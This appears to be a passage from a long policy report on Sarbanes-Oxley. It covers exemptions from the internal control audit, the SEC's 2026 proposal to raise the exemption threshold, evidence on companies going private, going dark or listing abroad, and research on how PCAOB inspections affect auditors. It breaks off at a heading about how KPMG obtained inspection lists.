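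This created a second natural experiment, under Standard 5 and with auditors who had long experience of auditing internal controls. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement*, compared the newly exempt companies with companies that still had to comply. According to the SEC's summary of the paper, far fewer of the newly exempt companies had their controls audited after the change, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often managers reported material weaknesses or in the quality of their financial reporting.

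This is the best evidence that the audit can be dropped without much harm, because only the exemption changed and the other requirements of 2002 stayed in place. But the evidence comes from an unusual group. A company with almost no sales has few ways to misstate them, and the SEC notes that companies with little or no revenue restate less often than others. The newly exempt companies' controls had also been audited recently, and it may take years for controls to weaken and for the resulting errors to be discovered. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Ge and colleagues, who studied small companies of all kinds, many with ordinary sales, stock and debts.

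Simple comparisons of exempt and covered companies can't settle the matter. From 2021 to 2023, 5.4 percent of the small exempt companies later had to withdraw and reissue a year's accounts, compared with 4.8 percent of the mid-sized companies whose controls auditors had tested. Both figures exclude emerging growth companies. The gap is small, but the exempt group includes many companies with hardly any revenue, which lowers its rate.

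The groups differ more in how long weaknesses last. On average from 2021 to 2024, managers reported ineffective controls at 42 percent of exempt companies, 16 percent of mid-sized covered companies and 5 percent of the largest. Of the exempt companies with ineffective controls in 2024, 69 percent had reported them for four years running, compared with 30 percent of the mid-sized companies with ineffective controls. Managers of small companies evidently report weaknesses even without an auditor's opinion, but disclosure alone often doesn't get them fixed. Some of these companies may be too small to hire enough accountants, in which case an audit would confirm the weakness every year without fixing it.

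### What the audit costs today

Auditors charge a single fee for the whole audit, so companies do not publish what they pay for the opinion on controls. GAO looked instead at the total audit fees of 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year the companies lost it. They had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, in part because some companies pay for a trial run, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a separate analysis that adjusted for revenue, companies that had to comply paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

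Companies incur internal costs on top of the audit fee. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. In a 2023 survey of more than 500 people at companies that comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, the consulting firm Protiviti found that internal compliance costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with a single location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. Most of this spending would continue under an exemption, however, because managers would still have to assess the controls.

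Larger companies pay more in total but less in proportion to their size. In Protiviti's figures, internal costs are $1 million to $1.3 million at companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and about $1.8 million at larger ones. A company with $20 billion in revenue might therefore have less than twice the internal costs of one with $2 billion.

GAO found disagreement about whether costs are still rising. One audit committee member said that auditors spent 8,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012, and that the audit fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands, and associations of auditors and executives also blamed its inspections. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to it had changed since 2007. Fees at the 98 companies did not change significantly between 2019 and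 2023, which suggests the member's experience was unusual.

### The proposal to exempt companies below $2 billion

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt every company with a public float below $2 billion, and every company that has been public for less than five years, whatever its size. A company's float would have to stay above $2 billion for two years in a row before it lost the exemption. The SEC would also average the float over ten trading days instead of measuring it on a single day, so that a brief jump in the share price could not change a company's status.

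| Company | Audit of controls now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | No | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue below $100 million | No | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes, except emerging growth companies | No |
| Float of $700 million to $2 billion | Yes, after about a year as a public company | No |
| Float of $2 billion or more, public for less than five years | Yes, after about a year as a public company | No |
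| Float of $2 billion or more, public for at least five years | Yes | Yes |

The change would exempt 1,596 companies from the audit, or 26.7 percent of companies that file reports with the SEC. Some would still need one, because banking rules separately require many banks to have their controls audited. Georgiev (2026) calculates that the number of companies required to have their controls audited would fall by 58 percent. Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan in its current form.

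The SEC justifies the $2 billion threshold by comparing it with the one it set in 2005, when it first created a separate category for the largest companies. That threshold, a float of $700 million, then covered about 18 percent of companies and nearly 95 percent of the market's value. It now covers 35 percent of companies, while a $2 billion threshold would cover about 19 percent of companies and 93.5 percent of the value. This is a fair argument for updating the definition of a large company, but a weaker one for the exemption, because the threshold for control audits in 2005 was $75 million. The proposal would exempt some companies with floats of $1 billion or more, and companies of that size have had to comply since the rule began.

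The SEC concedes that auditors' testing makes reports on controls and financial statements more reliable, and that the change would probably sacrifice some of this reliability. It also cites research that links weak controls to more restatements, fraud and insider trading. As evidence on the other side, it cites McCallen and colleagues' finding, and it cautions that most of the research dates from the 2000s, when the audit cost more and brought larger benefits. It expects less harm at the companies the change would exempt than at those already exempt, because they are larger and more analysts follow them, and because any weakening of their controls would be gradual.

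Larger companies have fewer weaknesses to find, but Zhang's comparison suggests that the audit also burdens them less. The proposal would newly exempt 964 companies that the SEC now classes as large and 632 that it classes as mid-sized. If these companies have weaknesses as often as others in their classes, roughly 150 of them report ineffective controls in a typical year. Under the proposal, investors would depend on managers alone to disclose these weaknesses.

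The SEC also points out that fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies chose to have their controls audited in 2024, which suggests that most managers think the audit costs more than it is worth. But managers weigh the audit's effects on their own company, and the SEC acknowledges that they may ignore its wider benefits, such as greater confidence in the market. Some may also decline the audit to avoid scrutiny.

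The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also cuts many other disclosures, would save companies about $1.9 billion a year, against costs of $73,920. The cost figure covers only extra paperwork at a few companies. The SEC put no dollar value on worse information for investors, so the two figures can't show whether the benefits exceed the costs. Exempting more companies from the control audit accounts for only part of the saving. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. That is about $250,000 for each newly exempt company, close to GAO's estimate of $219,000.

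Audit firms have an obvious interest in opposing the plan. Georgiev supports simpler rules but raises several objections to this version:

- **The five-year rule would exempt giants.** GE Vernova, an energy company that separated from General Electric, has a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. Its auditor already gives an opinion on its controls. It would lose that requirement because it has not yet reported separately for five years. Reddit, with a float of $21 billion, would also be exempt.
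- **Total market value is the wrong test.** The SEC stresses that companies worth 93.5 percent of the market would remain covered. Georgiev replies that the disclosure rules protect investors in each company, so the soundness of the largest companies' reports does not help someone who owns shares in a smaller one.
- **The SEC may lack the authority.** Congress exempted companies that fall outside two categories of larger company and left the SEC to define those categories. Georgiev doubts that this power extends to exempting most public companies from a duty that Congress imposed on them. Courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic importance.
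- **The promised benefit is uncertain.** The SEC hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public, but Georgiev considers the evidence for this mixed at best.

The objection to the five-year rule is the hardest to answer. The case for exempting small companies is that they can't spread fixed costs over much revenue, but GE Vernova had revenue of about $38 billion in 2025. It has also already built its controls, which a new company may need time to do. Georgiev suggests that companies now classed as large should keep that status, and that large spin-offs should have a much shorter wait.

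The case against the $2 billion threshold is less clear, because no study of the exemption has covered ordinary companies of this size. The research on the $75 million threshold covers companies less than a tenth as large, and the 2020 exemption reached only companies with little revenue. If the SEC exempted companies in stages, starting with those below $700 million, it could measure the effect on restatements before exempting larger ones.

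The public comment period ended on July 20, 2026. In September the SEC's rulemaking activity list still showed the plan as a proposed rule.

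## Counting the companies that left or avoided public markets

A company can avoid the audit of its controls, and most of its other duties under Sarbanes-Oxley, by leaving the public market or never entering it. Critics have long argued that the law's costs drove many companies to do this. Reason's *Sarbanes-Oxley Promised To Protect Investors. It Ended Up Freezing Them Out* (2025) repeats this argument, saying that initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public, became rarer after 2002, while private equity grew and ordinary investors "got pushed to the sidelines."

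The charge combines three decisions that need separate evidence. A listed company can go private, meaning a buyer acquires all its shares and trading stops. It can "go dark" by ending its reports to the SEC while outsiders continue to own and trade its shares. A company that has never listed in the United States, whether American or foreign, can decide not to list there.

Some departures may count in the law's favor. The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) quotes Coates and Srinivasan's finding that the companies that left were smaller and more prone to fraud than others, and that their shares were harder to trade. Most were worth less than $30 million.

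### Going private

The number of public companies that went private rose from 143 in 2001 to 245 in 2004, according to a GAO report summarized in IAS Plus' *US GAO report on SOx impact on small public companies*. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and firms' going-private decisions*, Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007) studied companies that went private between 1998 and May 2005 and found more deals per quarter after the law passed. They also found that share prices moved in line with rough measures of what each company stood to gain or lose from the law.

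Cheap financing and low share prices, which also encourage buyouts, could explain the increase too. Leuz (2007), in *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, warned that several of the findings might have other causes. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, then separated the companies whose shares went on trading from those whose shares did not:

| Year | Went dark | Went private |
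|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 28 | 23 |
| 1999 | 29 | 54 |
| 2000 | 14 | 72 |
| 2001 | 43 | 81 |
| 2002 | 65 | 61 |
| 2003 | 183 | 79 |
| 2004 | 122 | 66 |

This count shows no increase in going-private deals after 2002. Leuz and colleagues explain that Engel and colleagues had counted some companies that went dark as going private. GAO's total may also combine the companies that went private with those that went dark.

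*Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, 2009) compared takeovers of public companies in the United States with those in 17 other countries from 2000 to 2004. The foreign companies served as a comparison group because the law did not cover most of them. The researchers recorded whether each buyer was private or public, since a sale to a private buyer usually frees a company from the law, while a sale to an American public company does not. If the law drove companies out of public markets, private buyers' share of deals should have risen more in the United States than abroad.

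Kamar and colleagues found that, across companies of all sizes, private buyers' share of acquisitions did not rise more in the United States than abroad after Sarbanes-Oxley. For small companies, the share rose from 40 to 54 percent in the United States but only from 45 to 46 percent abroad, a difference of 13 percentage points. Small companies were those in the bottom quarter of their stock exchange by market value, with an average cutoff of about $18 million. The simple difference shrinks to about 7 points when the United States is compared only with Canada and Western Europe, although the full statistical model gives a stronger effect for that comparison.

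The effect on small companies came entirely in the first year after the law passed, when the estimated chance of a private buyer was 64 percent instead of 39. Sales of small American companies also rose that year, from 21 to 29 a quarter. Together these figures imply about ten extra private purchases a quarter, in a sample that leaves out many deals because of missing data.

Section 404 had not yet taken effect. Kamar and colleagues think the companies least suited to the new rules left early to avoid them. But a comparison with foreign companies can't separate the law's effect from that of other pressures on American companies after Enron.

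Sarbanes-Oxley probably had little to do with the large buyouts that its critics often cited. Buyers usually borrow to pay for a company. If they sell high-yield bonds to the public, the company must keep reporting to the SEC and remains subject to most of the law. Buyers who wanted to escape the law should therefore have avoided these bonds. Bartlett (2009), in *Going Private but Staying Public*, found that after 2002 the use of these bonds fell slightly in small and medium-sized deals but rose significantly in large ones.

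### Going dark

The law had a clearer effect on companies going dark. A company may stop reporting to the SEC if it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record, or fewer than 500 if its assets have stayed below $10 million for three years. Most investors hold their shares through a bank or broker, which counts as a single holder, so a company with thousands of investors can qualify.

Leuz and colleagues estimate that the law led about ten more companies a month to go dark through 2004, after allowing for stock market returns, recent IPOs and a time trend. The timing also suggests that Section 404 contributed. Departures increased after the SEC proposed rules for it in October 2002 and declined after the agency postponed the deadlines in February 2004.

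They compared the 484 companies that went dark with 2,061 that could have done so but kept reporting. The median company that went dark was worth about $4 million, compared with $59 million in the other group. Companies that went dark also grew more slowly and were more likely to be in financial trouble. A yearly compliance bill of $100,000 would equal 2.5 percent of a $4 million company's value, so many had a reason to stop reporting.

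Their share prices nevertheless fell by about 10 percent around the announcement. One reason is that the decision revealed bad news about a company's prospects. Prices fell further at companies that spent heavily on research, whose prospects outsiders find harder to judge. But investors may also have suspected that managers and controlling owners wanted to escape scrutiny, which would make it easier to hide poor results or use the company's money for themselves. Several findings support that suspicion for at least some companies:

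- Companies were more likely to go dark if they had few independent directors, no institutional shareholders, unusually large accruals, or more cash than their growth prospects seemed to require.
- Prices fell less at banks, which still had to report to their regulators, and at companies that needed shareholders to approve the plan or sell their shares back.
- Companies were less likely to go dark if their home state required them to give shareholders financial statements.
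- Only 44 of the 484 companies posted financial statements online afterward, although this would have cost little.

After 2002, financial distress became a weaker predictor of going dark and excess cash a stronger one. This suggests that some insiders took their companies dark because the law had increased scrutiny and penalties, as well as costs. Marosi and Massoud (2007), in a paper also called *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, likewise found that companies were more likely to go dark if insiders owned more of their shares and institutions owned fewer, and that compliance costs were an important motive.

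Going dark is worse for investors than going private, because they still own the shares but no longer receive the reports. An SEC advisory committee recommended counting the investors who hold shares through each bank or broker, which would have made it harder for companies to leave public markets. The law seems to have become a less common reason for leaving. Keltner (2023) found that fewer of the companies going private or dark had cited it since 2017.

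### Foreign companies

Foreign companies can choose among several countries' stock exchanges, so they should be among the first to avoid an expensive American rule. But strict rules can also attract them. A company from a country with weak courts may list in the United States to show investors that it accepts close scrutiny, a practice known as bonding.

Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, studied foreign companies that listed in the United States or Britain between 1995 and 2006. They modeled each company's choice using its size, industry, home country and auditor, along with conditions on the exchanges, then checked whether the choices changed after 2002. Large companies choosing between American exchanges and London's main market were as likely as before to pick the United States. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and AIM, London's market for smaller companies,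 became less likely to pick Nasdaq.

The kinds of companies seeking a foreign listing had also changed, which explains nearly half of the decline in the American share. Piotroski and Srinivasan used companies' choices before 2002 to predict where later ones would list. The companies that chose London when predicted to choose the United States were worth about $36.5 billion in total, and were mostly small and less profitable. Those that chose the United States when predicted to choose London were worth about $24.6 billion in total, and nearly all came from emerging markets, as the bonding idea would suggest. The study leaves out companies that avoided both countries, so it may understate the number that the law deterred.

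Foreign companies already listed in the United States could also leave, but the SEC made this very difficult until 2007. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2008), in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, found that departures jumped once the SEC eased the procedure. The companies that left had been growing more slowly and needed less new capital than those that stayed. Some may have wanted to leave since 2002, so the low number of departures before 2007 is poor evidence that foreign companies were content with the law.

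### Why the number of listed companies halved

The United States had more than 8,000 public companies in the 1990s and has about 4,000 today, according to Columbia Business School. The number peaked in 1996, six years before Sarbanes-Oxley. Chicago Booth counts about 5,500 in 2000, so more than half of the decline probably came before the law, although counts differ in which companies they include.

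The fall in IPOs fits the law's timing a little better, though it began when the technology bubble burst, before Congress passed the law. In *Where Have All the IPOs Gone?*, Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) counted an average of 310 IPOs a year from 1980 to 2000 and 99 a year from 2001 to 2012. They found very little support for blaming regulation and argued that small companies now gain more by selling themselves to larger ones. A company with a promising new drug, for example, can reach patients sooner through a buyer that already has factories and a sales force. According to The D&O Diary, Coates and Srinivasan also called the evidence that the law reduced IPOs "weak at best" in their review.

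Mergers also removed companies that were already listed. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2017), in *The U.S. Listing Gap*, compared the United States with countries that had similar institutions and levels of development, and found that by 2012 it had far fewer listed companies than expected. They attributed 54 percent of the gap to a shortage of new listings and 46 percent to a high rate of departures, which occurred because companies were buying listed rivals unusually often. They ruled out the reforms of the early 2000s as the cause because the gap had opened before them.

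Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, point to another law, one that loosened the rules for private companies. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, passed in the year of the peak, let companies raise private money across the country without satisfying each state's rules, and let private funds take on more investors. Startups could then grow large without selling shares to the public, and founders who wanted to keep control had less reason to list.

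Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, estimated how much of the decline comes from regulatory costs. Like Dharmapala, they measured how far companies hold down their public float to stay below regulatory thresholds, but they used several thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. They put the total cost of various disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median public company's market value, which would be about $20 million for a company worth $500 million.

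Changes in regulatory costs account for only 7.4 percent of the fall in IPOs after 2000, according to UVA Darden. These costs affect decisions to go public more than decisions to go private. The Cato Institute's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* explains that a company pays some of them when it first lists and can't recover them by leaving. However, the method may miss the costs of rules that apply to every public company, because companies can't avoid those rules by staying below a threshold.

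### Whether lighter rules would bring listings back

The SEC presents its 2026 proposal partly as a way to revive listings. It says the number of companies filing annual reports on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and that companies now regularly raise more capital in private markets than in public ones. It argues that new listings would give investors more choice and more information about the companies they invest in.

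The SEC also cites research that lists regulation as one of several reasons companies stay private, along with mergers, plentiful private capital and the growth of passive investing. With so many other reasons, the research doesn't show that lighter rules would make much difference.

Critics reply that the real problem is private markets, where companies can raise money without publishing accounts. Offerings under the most common exemption from SEC registration raised nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025, up from $588 billion in 2009. If private money stays this easy to raise, companies may have little reason to list even under lighter rules. Weaker disclosure could also make investors more wary of public shares.

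Congress tried a similar approach in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, which created a category called emerging growth companies. These companies were exempt from control audits and could also publish fewer years of accounts when they went public, file draft documents confidentially and sound out large investors before committing to an offering. Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, estimated that the act led to 21 more IPOs a year, an increase of 25 percent, after allowing for market conditions. The increase was largest among companies that revealing plans to competitors would harm most, such as drug developers. These companies were also more likely to use the confidential filings and early talks with investors, so these provisions may have mattered more than the audit exemption.

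Those 21 IPOs equal about a tenth of the drop that Gao and colleagues recorded, from 310 a year to 99. Ewens and colleagues' 7.4 percent of that drop would be about 16 IPOs a year. The estimates cover different periods and rules, but both suggest that lighter regulation can add some listings without reversing most of the decline. The JOBS Act also made it easier to stay private. It raised the number of shareholders at which a company had to report to the SEC from 500 to as many as 2,000.

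The 2026 proposal may add fewer listings than the JOBS Act did, because most newly public companies are already exempt from the control audit. Much of the saving would go to companies that are already public, and Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs have less influence on whether companies leave public markets than on whether they enter them.

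## Inspecting the auditors

After 2002, public companies still chose and paid their auditors, but the auditors now had to let PCAOB inspectors review their files. The inspections also help enforce the other reforms. Without them, few outsiders would learn that an audit firm had sold a client a banned service, or had approved a company's internal controls after barely testing them.

An audit firm can't choose its inspector the way a company chooses its auditor. Under Section 109 of Sarbanes-Oxley, public companies cover most of the PCAOB's costs through a yearly fee that rises with their market value, and audit firms pay smaller fees. Neither companies nor audit firms can withhold the money if they dislike the results of an inspection.

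### How an inspection works

More than 1,600 audit firms around the world have registered with the board, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Those that regularly audit more than 100 public companies face an inspection every year. Firms that regularly audit 100 or fewer face one at least every three calendar years, with a few exceptions. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the main steps:

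1. Inspectors select some of the firm's completed audits, usually the most recent, partly at random and partly by risk. The firm has no say in the choice.
2. Within each audit, they select the areas to review. They favor complex or important accounts, accounts with a high risk of material error, and areas where auditors have often fallen short before.
3. They read the auditor's files on those areas and interview the audit team.
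4. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they are still not satisfied, they send the firm a written comment form, and the firm can reply in writing.
5. The PCAOB considers the reply and decides what to put in its report.

Suppose an auditor relied on a finance manager's review of sales that staff had recorded before shipment. The audit file records only that the manager confirmed doing the reviews, and when inspectors ask what else the auditor checked, the team has nothing to show them. The company's sales figures may be correct, but the PCAOB would list the audit in Part I.A of its report because the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed.

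| Part of the report | Contents | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion | Yes, but a letter replaces the company's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of the PCAOB's standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules, including some that the firm itself reported | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control | Only if the firm does not fix the problem within 12 months |

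For Part II, inspectors look at how the firm runs its audit business. They may ask whether it promotes partners for careful auditing or for winning clients, how it decides which clients to accept, and how it supervises the foreign affiliates that do part of its work. They also look for common causes of faults in individual audits. If the firm fixes a problem to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the board never publishes the criticism. This gives the firm a strong reason to act, but it also keeps investors from learning about the problems it fixed.

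A deficiency in Part I.A usually does not mean the company's accounts are wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public reports but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. Only about one in 19 of the deficient audits that Doxey and colleagues counted led to a restatement. A deficiency is not a disciplinary finding either, though inspectors can refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC.

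Inspectors also see only a small part of a large firm's work. From 2010 to 2013, they reviewed an average of 50 to 67 audits a year at each of the four largest firms (DeFond and Lennox 2015, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*). Each of those firms issued more than 700 opinions on internal controls a year, so inspectors reviewed fewer than one audit in ten. The results could also come late. The PCAOB began an inspection of Deloitte in October 2009 and published the report in December 2011.

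### Comparing auditors inside and outside the system

Every American firm that audits public companies is subject to inspection, so researchers have no comparable American firms outside the system. They have relied instead on differences in the timing of inspections and on foreign auditors.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) uses the staggered start of inspections, which reached most foreign firms after most American ones. In an early version of the study, which DeFond and Lennox summarize, share prices responded more strongly to a given earnings surprise after inspections began. Because inspections began at different times, the general recovery of confidence after Enron is unlikely to explain the change. The result shows that investors trusted the reported profits more, but not that the audits had improved.

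Foreign companies listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's for many years, kept PCAOB inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it could not. Before inspections began, the two groups showed no observable difference. Afterward, the auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The improvement appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one.

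The similarity beforehand makes this good evidence that the prospect of inspection changes how auditors behave, but it is less certain that all three changes mean better audits. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia found that inspectors were more likely to identify deficiencies in audits with a going-concern warning. He suggests that some auditors use the warning to protect themselves when a client is in trouble. More warnings could therefore mean that auditors became more cautious without doing more work. The reports of material weaknesses and the lower level of suspected manipulation are harder to explain this way.

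If inspections make accounts more believable, companies should find it easier to raise money. Shroff (2019) tested this on companies outside the United States in *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections*. When an auditor received a report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital equal to 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets, relative to comparison companies.

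An earlier draft, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff 2015), explains that an inspection can improve the accounts, while publishing its results can change what outsiders believe about them, and that the two happen at different times. Part of the effect seems to come through lenders. After inspections, loan contracts more often included financial covenants. In these, a borrower promises to keep figures such as its debt within set limits, which is of little use to a lender that doubts the borrower's accounts.

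Shroff found larger effects at companies that were short of funds, and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Partner rotation in China also brought the largest gains where other checks were weak. But the effect of inspections on fundraising was also stronger in countries with low corruption and a strong rule of law. Inspections may therefore help most where courts work well but no local regulator yet inspects auditors.

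### What auditors change after a critical report

The studies of foreign auditors measure the effect of becoming subject to inspection. DeFond and Lennox examined whether American audit firms respond to inspectors' findings. They studied audits of internal controls, where the PCAOB suspected that audit quality had declined.

Adverse opinions on companies' controls became less common after 2005. To test whether better controls explained the drop, DeFond and Lennox looked separately at companies that later had to restate their accounts, a sign that their controls had been weak. Among these companies, the share that received an adverse opinion from one of the four largest audit firms fell from 19.9 percent in 2005 to 3.8 percent in 2010. Better controls can't easily explain that fall, so auditors were probably missing more weaknesses.

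In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on internal controls. The inspectors then criticized some audit firms far more than others. DeFond and Lennox examined 13,933 of these opinions for the financial years 2010 to 2013. They compared each firm's opinions after harsher and milder inspection reports, and allowed for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

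Audit firms issued more adverse opinions after harsher inspection reports. When the share of inspected audits with control-related deficiencies rose from 2.7 percent to 38.5 percent, the estimated chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0 percent to 5.2 percent.

An auditor could also issue more adverse opinions just to look strict. DeFond and Lennox made several checks for this:

- Companies whose accounts were wrong at the time received more adverse opinions after a critical report. The increase did not fall disproportionately on companies with no known misstatement.
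- Firms that had issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get better results from it.
- Deficiencies unrelated to controls had no significant effect on opinions about controls.
- Audit fees rose after critical reports, as they would if auditors were doing more work. The rise was statistically significant only at the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year.

The checks make a change in auditors' work the most likely explanation, but the design can't fully rule out that worsening controls at one firm's clients led to both more criticism and more adverse opinions. The gain was also modest in absolute terms, since the share of the four largest firms' clients with misstated accounts that received an adverse opinion had recovered to only 9.0 percent by 2013. That is well below the one-third that Rice and Weber found, partly because DeFond and Lennox also counted misstatements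 that companies had not blamed on weak controls.

Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, followed individual audits after inspectors had reviewed them. When inspectors reported a deficiency, the firm put more effort into that audit and into uninspected audits by the same office or partner. One finding can therefore improve audits that inspectors never review, which is important because they review fewer than one in ten.

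When inspectors found nothing to report, however, the auditor later put less effort into that client, and the quality of the client's accounts declined. Aobdia concluded that auditors and companies in several cases move toward the level of work needed to avoid a finding. An auditor that had been doing more than the minimum may learn from a clean inspection that it can do less.

Some of the decline may only be a return to normal. Large audit firms also inspect their own work, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality* (Aobdia and Petacchi) found that teams can often predict which audits their firm will choose. They concentrate their effort on those audits, which raises their chance of a good rating. If teams can also guess which audits the PCAOB will choose, their effort on those audits would be unusually high in the year of an inspection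 and would fall afterward whatever the result. Selecting more audits at random would make the choices harder to predict, but inspectors would spend less time on the riskiest audits.

### The small auditors that left

Inspections can also improve the average audit by driving out bad auditors. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. Compared with the auditors that stayed, they were more likely to have avoided the accounting profession's peer reviews and to have broken PCAOB rules, and they had received worse peer review and inspection reports. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning from the next auditor. DeFond and Lennox concluded that inspections had given low-quality auditors a reason to leave.

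*Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors* (Fargher, Jiang and Yu, 2018) tested this conclusion with different measures. It found that the auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that replaced them, judged by discretionary accruals and by how often clients restated their accounts.

The two studies measure different things. Several of DeFond and Lennox's measures reflect how well an audit firm complied with its reviewers, and a small firm that planned to give up its few public clients had little reason to prepare for a review. Their going-concern result reflects audit quality more directly, but a new auditor may issue a warning mainly to protect itself. Restatements track known audit failures better than other common measures do, which favors Fargher and colleagues. But small companies attract little outside scrutiny, so many of their errors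 may never surface. Audit firms did leave, but it remains doubtful that the worst ones were those that left.

### What clients and investors learn from the reports

A company choosing an auditor might use inspection reports to find a good one. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman 2010) found that clients learned less about audit quality from these reports than from the old peer reviews. American audit firms that received unfavorable reports did not lose a significant share of the market.

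The design of the reports helps to explain why. A peer review ended with an overall opinion on the firm. The PCAOB warns readers that its report is not a "balanced report card or overall rating tool", and it keeps most criticism of quality control secret. Clients may also hear little from their auditors. Some audit committees told the PCAOB that their auditors declined to discuss inspection results, according to FM magazine's *PCAOB gives audit committees guidance on inspections of audit firms* (2012). The board responded with a guide to questions that committees could ask.

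A clear verdict is useful only if it is accurate, though, and Andersen's last peer review was clean. If clients paid more attention to peer reviews, they may have been relying on reviews that were too favorable.

Aobdia's results suggest that clients do react when the criticism concerns their own audit. Companies were more likely to change auditors after inspectors found a deficiency in their audit, and less likely after a clean inspection. The public report doesn't name the company, but the company may find out when its auditor comes back to do the missing work. Some of the companies that switched may have wanted a better auditor, while others may have left because theirs had become more demanding.

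Investors seem to use inspection reports on smaller audit firms. When a listed company sells new shares, it usually has to offer them at a discount to the market price. *The Association Between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* found larger discounts at companies whose small auditors had received critical reports. The link was stronger for companies that few analysts followed and for those that had disclosed material weaknesses. Weak companies may choose weak auditors, so the reports may not cause all of the difference. But the pattern suggests that investors learn most from the reports when they have little other information.

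Inspections could improve audits even if no client or investor read the reports, because auditors have personal reasons to avoid a finding. Johnson and colleagues (2015) interviewed auditors and report that bad inspection results reduce auditors' pay and chances of promotion (cited in DeFond and Lennox).

### Work done for the inspector

The same pressure can lead auditors to do work that mainly protects them from inspectors. In interviews, auditors have described writing documentation with the inspector in mind. *PCAOB Inspections* (2019) draws on 55 surveys and 20 interviews of auditors of various ranks, collected between 2012 and 2017, and examines how they prepare for an inspection and cope with its consequences.

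Auditors also dispute what the findings mean. The auditors Johnson and colleagues interviewed often saw a finding as a difference of professional judgment rather than a failed audit. Others told the PCAOB that they had done the work but not recorded it. The board replied that inspectors also look for other persuasive evidence of the work, but that a spoken assurance alone is not enough. It also said it had considered and rejected the auditors' arguments about judgment for every deficiency it published.

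The inspectors' focus partly supports the complaint. In DeFond and Lennox's sample, inspectors criticized the testing of controls in about 17 percent of inspected audits and the auditor's assessment of a known weakness in about 2 percent. They never concluded that an auditor should have issued an adverse opinion but didn't. A firm could therefore satisfy the inspectors with thorough documentation even if its opinion was wrong.

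But if audit firms had improved only their paperwork, they would have had no reason to issue more adverse opinions, especially to companies whose accounts were wrong. Lamoreaux also found that auditors subject to inspection reported more material weaknesses. Inspections therefore probably do more than produce documentation. They may still lead auditors to do more useless paperwork along with more useful testing, with the higher fees paying for both. None of these studies separates the two, so they don't show whether the improvement was worth its cost.

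They also can't show whether inspections still improve audits, because all of them appeared by 2020 and most of the evidence comes from the system's early years. In August 2026 the PCAOB published new reports on the six largest firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvement in results at the four largest "astonishing" and questions its cause. Better audits would reduce the number of findings, but so would better-written files or more lenient inspectors.

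## Keeping the inspector reliable

An audit firm can also get good inspection results by learning in advance which files inspectors will open. The published results look the same whether the firm improved its audits, cheated or had a lenient inspector. Anyone who relies on them therefore needs other evidence that the inspector is still doing its job.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

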